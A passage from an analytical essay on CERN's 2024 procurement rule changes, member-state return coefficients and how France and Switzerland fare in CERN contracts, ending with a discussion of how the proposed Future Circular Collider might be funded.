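In June 2024 the Council unanimously changed the procurement rules. CERN presents the change mainly as a way to save time, after a comparison showed that its financial thresholds were much lower than those of similar organisations. The Council raised the threshold for full market surveys and decided that competitive contracts need the Finance Committee's approval only if they are worth 1.5 million francs or more. That summer CERN also widened limited tendering to 12 countries.

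France and Switzerland therefore voted for rules that can shut their own goods out of some tenders. This is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that local firms dictate how the hosts vote. The two countries could not have blocked the change alone, so voting no would have annoyed the other members without protecting their own firms. The higher thresholds may also benefit the hosts by helping firms that CERN's staff already know. CERN also plans to use limited tendering for only a small part of its purchases and not for on-site services, where French and Swiss firms are strongest.

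The hosts may have softened the proposals in committee before the unanimous vote, or they may have had no objection to them. Either way, they did not get to write the purchasing rules alone, and the published result moved slightly against their firms.

### Why the return goal costs the hosts so little

The number of very poorly balanced countries, those with a supply coefficient below 0.4, fell from nine to five in the results for 2019 to 2022. Unnervik credited CERN's measures, especially limited tendering, but warned that countries just above 0.4 might fall below it again. CERN met its goal of having no more than three such countries in 2024, a year early, and again in 2025.

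The goal counts countries, not money, so CERN can meet it by moving very small sums. In the 2019–2022 results, the full members below 0.4 were Bulgaria, Denmark and Israel. With the contribution shares that CERN lists for 2026 and the 269 million francs that CERN spent on supplies in 2023, it would take about 1.6 million francs a year to bring all three up to 0.4:

| Country | Share of contributions | Coefficient, 2019–2022 | Extra orders needed each year (million francs) |
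|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 0.42% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Denmark | 1.87% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Israel | 2.33% | 0.21 | 1.19 |

French and Swiss firms received roughly 97 million francs for supplies in 2023. Even if these firms would otherwise have received all the extra orders, they would have lost less than 2% of this business.

The number of well-balanced countries also rose from 8 in the 2022 results to 11 in 2025. But four of the 11 are Associate Member States, some of which qualify only because they have reached their spending ceilings. Austria and Hungary have fallen below 1.0 after being well above it in 2022. Several countries below the hosts have changed places, while France and Switzerland have stayed in the well-balanced group throughout.

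### Whether the hosts' shares fell

France's share of supplies fell from about 28% in 2010–2013 to 17% in 2019–2022. At 2023 spending levels, the difference is worth about 30 million francs a year. A smaller French contribution cannot explain the whole drop, because France's return coefficient also fell by a third. Switzerland's share rose from about 16% to 19% over the same period, so the hosts' combined share of supplies fell from 44% to 36%, still about twice their share of contributions.

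Limited tendering cannot have caused much of the French decline, since CERN hardly used it before 2022. Alignment with the lowest bid may have contributed. The mix of purchases may have too, because a few large contracts for the LHC upgrade could move these percentages by several points. If the return rules were the main cause, Switzerland's share would probably have fallen too, since it was much further above the target than France's.

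CERN's classification of both hosts as well balanced is not very informative for the years since 2022, because Switzerland could lose three-quarters of its supply contracts and still qualify.

On-site services may matter more to the hosts over the next few years. CERN expects to spend much more on maintenance, electrical work and transport during the long shutdown to upgrade its accelerators. If the hosts keep their share of on-site services, which was about 71% in 2019–2022, their total income from CERN could rise even as the rules for supplies become stricter.

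### Paying for the Future Circular Collider

CERN's members now have to decide on a much larger project, the Future Circular Collider, which would need a new underground ring about 90 kilometres long. At a meeting in Budapest in 2026, the Council asked CERN's management to prepare the decision and seek political support and funding, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* from Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for particle physics. The Council wants to be able to approve or reject the collider by 2028.

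The 1994 bargain is a precedent for an extra contribution from the hosts. For every billion francs that the collider costs, they would contribute an extra 100 million at the 10% rate that Britain and Germany originally demanded, or about 69 million at the rate they finally accepted. France and Switzerland could again offer land, staff and construction work as part of the sum.

The argument for such a payment is stronger than it was for the LHC. CERN already had the LHC's main tunnel, so most of the money could go into magnets and other equipment that firms anywhere in Europe could make. The new collider needs a tunnel more than three times as long, and host firms have won nearly all of CERN's civil engineering since 1999. A project this large would attract large foreign builders, which might reduce the hosts' share of the contracts, but many of the wages would still go to people living near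 Geneva.

Members that want more contracts as well as more money will also have a chance to ask for them, because the collider will require "a thorough reappraisal" of how CERN buys, according to its procurement strategy. The Council could extend limited tendering to more of the equipment or raise the 0.4 target for services. Either change would need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so France and Switzerland would need seven allies to block it.

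Much as before December 1994, the hosts can offer to pay more but cannot make the other members contribute. If the collider goes ahead, they will keep CERN's main machine on their territory for another generation. CERN is already paying consultants to help organise public debates in both countries. It will need French and Swiss consent to dig, so either host could stop the project, but doing so would mean giving up the site and the contracts that come with it.
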